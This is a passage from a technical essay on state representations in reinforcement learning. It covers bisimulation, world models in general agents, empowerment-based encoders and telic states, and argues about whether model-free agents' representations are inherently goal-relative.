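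Bisimulations are harder to combine than Q*-irrelevant abstractions, because a common refinement of two bisimulations need not be a bisimulation. Suppose the agent receives a card with two numbers on it, which it can cash or refuse. From state s the card is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and from state t it is (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Cashing the card gives a reward equal to the first number under the first goal and the second number under the second goal, while refusing it gives a reward of 0.5 under either goal. For each goal alone, s and t are bisimilar, since the number that sets the reward for cashing is 0 or 1 with equal probability from both states. The common refinement therefore merges them.

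Now let the reward be the sum of the two. From s, the agent can cash (1, 1) for 2 and refuse (0, 0) for 1, an average of 1.5. From t, it always gets 1, whether it cashes or refuses. Merging s and t is therefore safe for each of the two goals but not for their sum. To cover the sum, one can group states that have the same pair of rewards and then run Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm, which separates s from t because they lead to different cards. This problem arises only with random transitions, because when transitions are deterministic, two states that both bisimulations merge always lead to two states that both merge.

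### Agents that can pursue any goal

An agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must know how its environment works, even if no one trained it to make predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They assume a finite, fully observed environment with no reward function and with transition probabilities that don't change over time. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The eight-state example fails the last condition because the agent can't leave T.

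Goals replace rewards. A simple goal is to be in one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is a choice between sequential goals, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input. For every composite goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

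From such a policy alone, Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(1 - P(s'|s,a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets on how often an action will slip. The agent starts with action a to bet on at most k slips in the next ten attempts, or with action b to bet on more than k, so its first move reveals its choice. Suppose the action slips 30 per cent of the time. The chance of at most two slips is then 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An agent that always chooses the likelier bet therefore starts with b when k is 2 and with a when k is 3. This switch gives an estimate of 3/10 for the chance of a slip.

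With n at 101, δ at 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the requirement without knowing that some rare transitions are possible. For any δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the depth n grows.

The result has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal whatever the value of a given transition probability, so no one can infer that probability from its policy. Such an agent only has to rank its actions by their immediate chance of success. An action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time ranks above one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and it would rank the same if it succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

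An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4 per cent.

Which states an agent can merge depends largely on which states its goals can refer to. The theorem's goals can refer to any state, including "the depot with red walls", so an agent that merged red with grey would fail some of them. If no goal mentioned colour and colour affected nothing else, the same method would recover only the transitions between locations. The theorem also does not apply to an agent with a single reward function. In the eight-state example, always going right is optimal, but it would also be optimal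 with many other transitions. For a general agent, the theorem shows that the agent's policy across all goals contains information about the transitions, but Richens and colleagues stress that it does not establish how the agent uses that information, for example whether it plans.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first extension allows the agent to act at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with δ at one half could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but with larger constants.

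The second extension covers agents that do not fully observe the state, and the same limit holds. This seems to imply that an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities of its environment. The reason is that Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The goals also have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can act at random and will eventually make all the attempts that the bet requires. It uses its knowledge only to choose the better bet. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal and know nothing about the hidden states. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover in that case, and notes that a penalty for taking longer might also invalidate the result.

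Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. With bets between two sequential goals, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

### Why bisimulation needs a reward or a substitute

An agent may have to learn its encoder before anyone has chosen a goal. One might try to make bisimulation independent of goals by deleting the reward condition and keeping the transition condition. But a single class that contains every state always meets the transition condition, as it did when every reward was zero. The bisimulation metric collapses in the same way. Without the reward term, its equation is

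$$d(s,t) = \gamma \max_a W(d)\bigl(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,a)\bigr)$$

The equation's only solution sets all distances to zero. The transition condition only carries existing distinctions back from later states to earlier ones, so without a reward, some other signal has to create the first distinction.

The options differ in what they treat as relevant. The next table compares them on three details from earlier examples, assuming each option works as intended. The light changes by itself and determines whether the agent pays a fine for crossing, but it doesn't affect how anything moves.

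| Method | First distinction comes from | Randomly repainted walls | Counter that never affects reward | Light that affects only the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bisimulation | reward | discards | discards | keeps |
| empowerment | which skill led to a future state | discards | keeps | discards |
| action-bisimulation | which action led to the next state | discards | keeps | discards |
| JEPA-Bisim | a minimum spread of the vectors | not determined | not determined | not determined |

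### Controllability and empowerment

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, start from empowerment, which measures how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. Let Z be a skill, meaning one of a set of policies, and let S⁺ be a state the agent reaches later. The empowerment of a starting state s₀ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(z|s_0)} I(Z; S^+ \mid s_0)$$

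The mutual information I measures how well the later state identifies the skill the agent used. With four equally likely skills, I is two bits if each skill always leads to a different place, because the later state then identifies the skill, and zero if all four lead to the same place.

To maximise this quantity, the agent trains a network to guess the skill from the starting state and the later state, with a separate encoder for each. The forward encoder, for starting states, gives the same vector to states with the same possible futures, even if the agent must use different actions to reach those futures. In this respect it resembles an MDP homomorphism. The backward encoder, for later states, merges states that the agent reaches in the same ways. Suppose a door is randomly locked or open when the agent arrives. The backward encoder merges the two cases because the same behaviour leads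 to both. The forward encoder separates them because more futures are possible when the door is open.

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into the part the agent can control, the part it can't control but that affects the first part, and everything else. They prove that some optimal set of skills doesn't depend on the third part. If the policies and both encoders retain no more information than necessary, the encoders don't depend on it either. They tested METRA, an empowerment method, on a maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen, with random noise added to the observations. Changing the relevant parts of the state produced about a thousand times as much variance in the vectors as changing the noise did. In the maze, a linear probe could recover the agent's position almost perfectly.

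Empowerment does not generally guarantee that an encoder keeps all of the other two parts, even if it ignores the third. Suppose that from either of two states, action a₁ always leads to J and action a₂ always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.5 from the other, and otherwise to L. Skills that maximize empowerment never use the third action, because a mixture of J and L reveals less about the skill than either one alone. If the agent also reaches the two states in the same ways, both encoders merge them. Merging them can make predictions about the third action inaccurate, but it does not hide the best action if rewards depend only on the state. The third action's value is then a weighted average of the values of the other two, so it cannot exceed the higher of them. The backward encoder keeps everything relevant to control if the controllable part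 is deterministic and, for any two of its states, the agent can reach both from some common starting state in n steps.

Under those conditions, the encoder suits every reward that depends only on the controllable part and whatever affects it. The method therefore still makes an assumption about goals, though a different one. A fine that depends on a traffic light violates this assumption. The driver can't change the light or tell its colour from the car's motion, so an encoder based on control discards it, and the agent can't learn to avoid the fine.

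Bastankhah and colleagues also tested how an encoder trained for bisimulation depends on the reward. They ran the code of Deep Bisimulation for Control in a two-dimensional maze, where the encoder's input was the agent's coordinates x and y plus five dimensions of noise. One reward was the negative distance to a fixed point, which depends on both coordinates. The other was the negative distance to a target value of x alone. With the second reward, the encoder became much less sensitive to y. Since the environment was otherwise the same, this is direct evidence that the reward affects what the encoder keeps. Even with the second reward, exact bisimulation would not always discard y, because a wall can make movement along x depend on y.

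The same experiment revealed an error unrelated to the goal. When the noise at one step was correlated with the noise at the next, the encoder became more sensitive to it, although neither reward depended on it. The learned transition model could predict the noise, so states with different noise had different predicted futures, and the loss kept their vectors apart. The true metric, computed starting from a distance of zero, would never have separated them.

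### Learning from actions or from predictions alone

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, keep the recursive form of bisimulation and replace the reward. They first train an encoder ψ so that another network can infer, from ψ(s) and ψ(s′), which action led from s to s′. Two states are action-bisimilar if they have the same ψ and every action has the same probability of leading to each class. The corresponding distance averages over actions chosen uniformly at random:

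$$d(s,t) = (1-c)\,\lVert \psi(s) - \psi(t)\rVert_1 + c\,\mathbb{E}_a\bigl[W(d)\bigl(P(\cdot|s,a), P(\cdot|t,a)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The constant c sets how much the future counts. With the first term alone, ψ may ignore a wall five steps from a robot, because only a wall right next to the robot changes what happens when it moves forward. The second term makes ψ account for the distant wall too, with a weight that falls with distance. Inferring the first of several actions from two observations several steps apart would also reveal the wall, but if the agent moves at random, many first actions could lead to the same result. Action-bisimulation needs to infer only single steps, so it can learn from random data.

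Rudolph and colleagues trained the encoder on such data without any reward, then used it to train agents to navigate a grid, a maze and photorealistic scans of buildings. These agents learned from fewer samples than agents that started from raw images. An encoder trained only on single steps also did surprisingly well, so part of the gain comes from inferring actions rather than from the recursion.

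An encoder trained to infer actions can keep irrelevant details if the agent's behaviour depends on them. If a robot tends to turn left when the walls are red, for example, the colour helps to infer the action, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. Bastankhah and colleagues demonstrated this with AC-State, a method that infers the first of several actions. Its encoder largely ignored irrelevant noise when 95 per cent of the behaviour in the training data was independent of it, but encoded more of it as that share fell to 60 and then 20 per cent. With empowerment, the agent chooses its own behaviour, so the method does not depend on someone else having collected suitable data.

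Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, drop the reward and add no information about actions or goals in its place. Their starting point is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts the encoder's next vector instead of the next image. Such models tend to hold on to backgrounds, because something that hardly changes is easy to predict. Toso and colleagues add a second encoder on top of a fixed, pretrained one, and train the distance between its vectors w and w′ to match the discounted distance between the predicted next vectors:

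$$\lVert w - w' \rVert_2 \approx \gamma\, \lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert_2$$

Here T is the learned transition model. If all the vectors were identical, the prediction error would be zero. To prevent the vectors from becoming identical, another term in the loss penalizes variation below a minimum. Toso and colleagues found that the pretrained features vary most in directions that encode the background, so they apply this term to the remaining directions.

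The two demands conflict because, in the on-policy recursion, the average distance is proportional to the average difference in reward, so without a reward term accurate predictions would shrink it to zero. Training therefore balances collapse against spread, and the definition of bisimulation does not determine which differences survive. The two actions in the formula also come from separate stored experiences and may differ, so the loss can push apart even two copies of the same state.

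In tests on a maze and a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, planning with JEPA-Bisim was nevertheless more robust to new backgrounds and moving distractions than planning with DINO-WM, the world model it extends, and its vectors were up to ten times smaller. The choice of directions for the required variation probably contributes to this robustness, since it reflects the designers' judgement that the most prominent visual features are background. If the most prominent feature were the object to be moved, the same choice could remove the requirement to keep information about it.

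## Is a model-free agent's state representation inherently goal-relative?

Methods that learn without a reward need some other signal to determine which states to distinguish. An agent that learns from reward alone and has no model of its environment has only the reward to go on. The claim that such an agent must therefore represent the world in terms of its goal can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

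### Four claims about goals and representations

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| reward-shaped | reward affected the representation during training |
| goal-relative | with a different reward, the agent would have merged different states |
| reward-revealing | someone who knew the representation could work out the reward |
| action-guiding | the representation itself tells the agent what to do |

Reward can shape a representation without making it goal-relative. Suppose an encoder starts with random weights that give every image its own vector, and training on reward changes every vector but never makes two of them coincide. The encoder then partitions the images in the same way whatever the reward is, with each image in its own class.

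A goal-relative representation also does not have to reveal the reward function. The bisimulation partition of the eight-state example depends on the reward, since it would have only one class if every reward were zero. But reversing the sign of every reward leaves the partition unchanged, so someone who knew only the partition could not tell whether the agent was seeking or avoiding the rewards at w and u.

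A representation can also reveal the reward function without containing enough information to choose good actions. Suppose the encoder maps each state to the immediate rewards for going left and going right, so that the reward function can be read off its output. In state r, both rewards are 0. Going right is worth 1 because it leads to w, but the vector doesn't show that going right is better. To choose well, the agent would also need to know where its actions lead.

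The converse implications also fail. The label "go right" gives the optimal action in all eight states, but it contains almost no information about the rewards.

### The argument and its premises

The case for inherent goal-relativity has four premises:

1. Training corrects the agent only for errors in its values or its actions.
2. To get these right, the agent needs no more distinctions than Q*-irrelevance preserves, and may need fewer.
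3. Training removes the distinctions that the agent doesn't need.
4. Which distinctions it needs depends on the reward.

If all four are true, the agent's goal affects which states its representation merges, so the representation is goal-relative. But this would not imply that the representation reveals the reward or guides action.

### Auxiliary losses and several tasks

Many model-free agents are trained on more than values and actions. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most deep reinforcement learning methods of the time added auxiliary losses. UNREAL, for example, learned to predict future pixels, and other agents learned an approximate one-step transition model. An agent that has to predict pixels can't ignore the colour of the walls, even if that colour never affects its reward.

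MR.Q, the agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also learns to predict how its environment changes. A version with a different target for these predictions scored 9 instead of 25 in Breakout and 1,176 instead of 2,471 in Alien, though it did slightly better in BankHeist. What an agent learns besides its values can therefore affect its performance a good deal.

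A defender of the argument can treat each auxiliary loss as another goal. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes auxiliary tasks built from pseudo-rewards, which the agent treats as if they were real. Suppose the delivery robot receives a pseudo-reward of 1 whenever it sees a red wall. Colour then matters for the pseudo-reward just as location matters for the deliveries, and the encoder's partition depends on both rewards.

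This reply keeps the first premise true by changing what "goal" means. The robot still acts only to deliver parcels, and that goal doesn't explain why its encoder keeps the colour. If its designers added enough pseudo-rewards, the encoder would have to keep every detail. Its representation would still be "relative to its goals", but that phrase would no longer exclude any representation.

Agents with many real goals are a harder case for the defender, because they may learn only values. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal state along with their current state and must reach the goal as quickly as possible. If the only reward is 1 on arrival and moves are deterministic, the optimal value of a state is γ^d, where d is the smallest number of steps to the goal. The distance can therefore be calculated from the value. With γ at 0.5, a value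 of 0.125 means that the goal is three steps away.

Park and colleagues represent each goal by its distance from every state. In a corridor of three squares, the goals are represented as (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). These vectors depend only on how the agent can move, and no single goal has a special influence on them. Park and colleagues prove that the current state and this representation of the goal are enough to choose the best action, and that the representation is unaffected by exogenous noise such as randomly repainted walls.

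An agent can learn values for many goals from recorded data without learning a transition model. It calculates each value as the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, and its policy takes the goal vector as input. Across 20 simulated tasks in robot movement and manipulation, these goal vectors consistently improved how well agents reached their goals.

The defender can answer that the representation discards the noise because of how the proof defines success. An agent has reached its goal if its observation and the goal's observation come from the same underlying state, so arriving at the grey depot counts as reaching the red one. If it didn't count, the representation would have to keep the colour. The vectors therefore depend on what the goals in the family can specify, but not on which one the agent is pursuing. Also, Park and colleagues' theorems are about how goals are represented,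 whereas the argument is about how the agent represents its current situation.

The first premise is therefore true of some model-free agents, such as a plain deep Q-network with one reward and no auxiliary loss, but not of model-free agents in general.

### Values of the policies along the way

Q*-irrelevance concerns optimal values, but a network spends most of its training estimating the values of worse policies. As an agent improves, it passes through a sequence of value functions, which Dabney and colleagues call its value-improvement path. Each function is at least as high as the one before it for every state and action, and the last one is Q*. They point out that a representation specialised to Q* may be unable to represent the earlier functions.

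This happens in the eight-state example if the agent begins by always going left. Both actions in q are then worth 0, as they are in T. Once the agent has learned to go right at u, q has the same action values as p.

An encoder that merged states with equal values would first group q with T and later with p. To represent both value functions exactly, it has to keep q separate from both T and p. This gives the six-class partition of Qπ-irrelevance, which has one more class than Q*-irrelevance requires.

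A deep network can adjust its encoder as the values change, but Dabney and colleagues warn that it may fit the current value function so closely that it has trouble fitting the next one. To counter this, they gave a standard agent the auxiliary task of learning its past value functions. The agent's mean and median scores on Atari games were about twice the baseline's.

The doubling shows that the extra distinctions can help, but not that the agent needs them. Q-learning with one table row for each Q*-irrelevant class still converges to the right values, even though its estimates for q and p are wrong along the way. So the second premise is correct about what is enough in principle if someone supplies the right classes in advance, but a network that has to discover the classes may need more.

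The defender can also accept the extra distinctions, because every value function on the path comes from the same reward. A different reward would have led to a different path and perhaps to different distinctions. Dabney and colleagues add that once an agent has reached a certain value function, only the later ones on its path matter. Near the end of training, little besides Q* still matters.

But two agents with the same reward can start from different policies and take different paths to Q*. If their encoders retain distinctions useful only early in training, the agents will end up with different partitions. Each partition would then partly reflect its agent's initial policy as well as its goal.

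### Tables and frozen encoders

Tabular Q-learning is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. In the four-cell grid with the goal in one corner, it learns 16 values, one for each state-action pair. Cells A and B are mirror images, but the table keeps a separate row for each under every reward. Halvagal and colleagues ran tabular Q-learning on their mouse maze and on a reduced version that merged its symmetric states. The agent learned faster in the reduced maze, which would not happen if ordinary Q-learning merged those states by itself.

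The same problem arises with deep networks, so it doesn't depend on whether a table is too simple to count as having a representation. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents on Atari games using encoders made of three convolutional layers with fixed random weights. The encoder turned each stack of four screens into 3,136 numbers, and training changed only the layers after it, including the policy and value outputs.

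Five such agents reached final scores between 16 and 20 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. In Breakout, three more scored 221, 303 and 351, while an agent that trained its encoder scored 388. The reward had no effect on the encoder weights of the first eight agents, so it did not affect which screens those encoders merge.

These agents learned slowly, needing at least 8.9 times as many steps to raise their average Pong score to zero as an agent that trained its encoder. That is a reason to train the encoder, but the frozen agents are still model-free.

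The best reply is that the discarding happens in later layers. On this view, the random layers serve as the agent's sensors, and its state representation begins with the first trainable layer. In Norton's agents, this layer had 64 units, but few remained active. One Pong agent finished with a score of 18.8 and only three active units. When Norton switched off an agent's active units, its score fell to −21, the lowest possible. Training seems to have reduced the screen to the few facts that Pong requires.

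*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) undermines that interpretation. Each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every screen, the unit always outputs zero and stops learning. Norton found that this happens more often when the layer's inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary. Pong's screens produce such inputs because their bright background hardly changes.

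Subtracting the average screen from every screen removed most of the problem. The number of working units in Pong rose from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63, though the game, the reward and the random encoders were the same. All of the agents reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none had done so within 50 million steps on the original screens. Norton withdrew an earlier conclusion that the number of working units measures a game's complexity. Because the count depends so heavily on the brightness of the background, it is not evidence that training keeps only what the goal requires.

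In Breakout, agents with frozen encoders remained far behind even after the subtraction. Training the encoder evidently helps there, but it could do so without making the features coarser.

The defender could go one step further and apply the argument to the output layer. Any network that computes Q* correctly gives the same outputs for two states with the same action values, so the third premise is then true by definition. But this doesn't show what the earlier layers have discarded.

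The weaker claim that training sometimes removes unneeded distinctions is more plausible. Weight decay can have this effect. Halvagal and colleagues also tracked the vectors of DQN and PPO during training and found that all pairs of states first became more similar. Later, similarity stayed high mainly for symmetric pairs in DQN and for pairs with the same best action in PPO. This pattern appeared before performance peaked. However, the frozen encoders show that an agent can learn to play well without any such change in its encoder.

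### Opposite rewards

One objection to the fourth premise is that agents with opposite rewards can share a bisimulation partition. For example, if one robot earns 3 for each delivery and another loses 3, both have to tell the door from the depot, but they can ignore the colour of the walls.

The defender can rightly reply that the argument is about agents that learn values or actions. Reversing the signs changed the Q*-irrelevant partition of the eight states: q left p's class and joined T. The objection applies only to encoders that aim for bisimulation. Even their partition depends on which differences affect the reward, though not on which outcomes the agent prefers.

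A more serious difficulty is that the reward alone does not determine the partition. With the rewards unchanged, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 separates p from r under Q*-irrelevance. Changing the transitions can have the same effect. DQN and PPO learned different similarities from the same reward in the same maze. The premise is only that the necessary distinctions depend on the reward, which is true. Saying that "the agent's goal carves up its states" would overstate the goal's role, because the environment, the discount factor and the learning algorithm also affect the partition.

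### Telic states

All these objections assume that states exist before any goal does, and that training may or may not merge them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) instead starts with the goal and uses it to define the states. This is the strongest case for goal-relativity because it requires no assumption about what training discards.

An experience, in their framework, is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal g is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. If the agent likes two distributions A and B equally, they write A ~ B with a subscript g. A telic state, from the Greek *telos* for "end" or "purpose", is a class of distributions that the agent likes equally. The goal therefore divides the set of all distributions, Δ(H), into the telic states

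$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\sim_g$$

Suppose six routes lead from your home to the park. If you care only about getting there, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two telic states, one for routes that pass a café and one for routes that don't.

The idea, which appeared earlier in *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023), draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. Dharmakīrti held that people put different objects under one concept because the objects serve the same purpose. A thirsty person may class various objects as cups because they all hold water, even if they have nothing else in common. In a modern example from Amir and colleagues, a person crossing a busy road needs to know whether the pedestrian signal is green, while a person hailing a taxi on the same road needs to know which cars are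 taxis and whether they are free.

Telic states are goal-relative by definition, but that is far from enough to show that a model-free agent's state representation is too. One reason is that telic states group distributions over whole experiences rather than situations in the environment. For example, two equally good routes may require different turns, so a walker still has to know which street she is on.

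Amir and colleagues propose a way to act on telic states. The agent finds the distribution most likely to have produced its history so far, and chooses an action based on that distribution's class. Taken literally, this method can discard information the agent needs to choose its next action. In their maze example, the agent prefers distributions that are more likely to reach the exit. Two unfinished paths fall into the same class because neither has reached the exit yet, even if the agent should turn left next on one and right on the other. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses information and may not be optimal.

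They also assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what experiences a policy will produce, so the agent is not model-free. The observations that make up an experience exist before they are sorted according to the goal, so the framework still depends on a description that does not come from the goal.

Opposite goals again lead to the same partition. Someone who wants coffee and someone avoiding the café because they owe its owner money will both divide the six routes into those that pass the café and those that don't. The partition depends only on which distributions the agent is indifferent between, so telic states are goal-relative but don't show which class the agent prefers. To choose its actions, the agent also needs the preference ordering.

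Telic states may also depend on the agent's limitations. No agent can detect tiny differences, so Amir and colleagues let it treat two distributions as equivalent if their probabilities of success differ by at most ε. As with other tolerances, the result need not be a partition. Their worked example avoids this problem by using fixed thresholds. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) also consider how far an agent can change its policy in one step. If a desirable telic state is out of reach, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one and revises the goal to match, so the goal and the representation depend on each other.

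The opposing view is that a state only describes the environment, and the reward evaluates it. Amir and colleagues trace this view to David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" and to the decision theory that followed. An MDP separates the two, since the reward is a function of the state but states are defined without reference to reward. In chess, the usual state records the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and who may still castle, and an agent trying to lose would need the same information as one trying to win.

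Physicists likewise describe a pendulum by its angle and angular velocity because these are enough to predict its motion. Amir and colleagues reply that prediction and control are goals too. They are, but a description that lets us predict everything is also useful for nearly any other goal, and that is a good reason to call it neutral.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one can be about the environment's states and the other about how an encoder groups them. The states can be independent of any goal even if the grouping depends on one. For example, the MDP contains a red depot and a grey depot whether or not the agent can tell them apart.

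### Do action values describe, direct or do both?

A partition of states doesn't show whether a representation guides action, because that depends on how the agent uses it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of a grocery list. The list is directive when used for shopping, because the contents of the bag should match it, and descriptive when used as an inventory, because it should match the contents of the bag.

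Some representations are both descriptive and directive. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive because it can serve this function only if there is food there. The call leads the chicks straight to action, without their first forming a belief about where the food is and combining it with a desire to eat. Millikan considers such representations more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which are useless until an animal can combine them by practical inference.

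Like the call, a row of the delivery robot's table both describes and directs. The row for the door gives 1 for driving and 4 for unloading, which is the discounted reward each action will bring if the robot acts optimally afterwards. These values would be wrong if the customer had stopped paying. The robot takes the action with the higher value, and it doesn't need to consult a separate representation of its goal because the values already include the reward.

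The row's descriptive and directive contents differ, as they do in the hen's call. If every reward doubled, the row would become 2 and 8, which would describe a different amount of reward but still lead the robot to unload. A single entry doesn't direct an action by itself, because a value of 4 for unloading would be no reason to unload if driving were worth 5.

Not all value estimates are directive. In PPO, the critic's estimates help to adjust the policy during training, but the agent never uses them to choose an action, so deleting the critic after training would not change what the agent does. The actor's output is clearly directive. By Millikan's reasoning about the hen, it is also descriptive, because the instruction to unload works as it should only if unloading is a good action in the current state.

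By Millikan's standard, the features used to compute action values can direct as well as describe. A bee may respond to another bee's dance by marking the location of nectar on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, Millikan counts both the mark and the dance as pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. Similarly, suppose one entry of the encoder's vector is high whenever the robot is at the door. The entry describes the robot's location, but if its only use is to produce action values, it also directs.

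The answer changes if the feature has other uses. If a second output predicts the next image, the entry for being at the door is also used for that prediction, whatever the robot does next. In Park and colleagues' agents, the policy receives the goal separately, so the same state information leads to different actions for different goals. That information is closer to Millikan's pure description, which has to be combined with a separate goal before it can guide action.

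Successor features separate the description of what happens from its evaluation. The robot's discounted count of deliveries is the description, and the reward for each delivery is the evaluation. Their product is the action value, which Q-learning stores as one number.

Millikan's account is hard to apply to a frozen random encoder. It derives a mechanism's function from what earlier instances did that caused more of them to exist. The eyeblink reflex, for example, persists because it sometimes keeps dirt out of the eye. Even a trained encoder fits this account only by analogy, with training in place of natural selection. Training did not select a random encoder's features, so they have no function of this kind, even though later layers can use them to find the ball in Pong.

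A full Q-learning table guides the robot's actions under every reward without merging any states, so a representation can guide actions without being goal-relative.

### What the argument establishes without "inherently"

Model-free agents with full tables or frozen encoders have state representations that aren't goal-relative, so goal-relativity isn't inherent in model-free learning. Arguments that these representations are goal-relative after all either change what counts as the representation or make the claim trivial.

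A weaker conclusion holds whether or not training discards what the agent doesn't need. An agent that computes Q* correctly must distinguish any two states with different action values. Which states those are depends on the reward, though the agent may distinguish other states as well. This requirement applies to tables and frozen encoders too. If a random encoder gave the depot and the door the same vector, training the later layers could not teach the robot when to unload.

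We can draw conclusions about which states the agent merges only if it learns from a single reward, without auxiliary losses that preserve other details. Its training must also remove distinctions that its outputs don't use, for example through weight decay or limited capacity. Its partition will then tend to depend on the reward, along with the transitions, the discount factor and whether it learns values or a policy.

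These conditions don't depend on whether the agent has a model. A model-based agent that learns only what affects its reward, as VIBES is designed to, also has a goal-relative representation. Park and colleagues' goal vectors come from model-free learning but don't depend on any one goal. The range of rewards an agent learns from therefore matters more than whether it learns a model.
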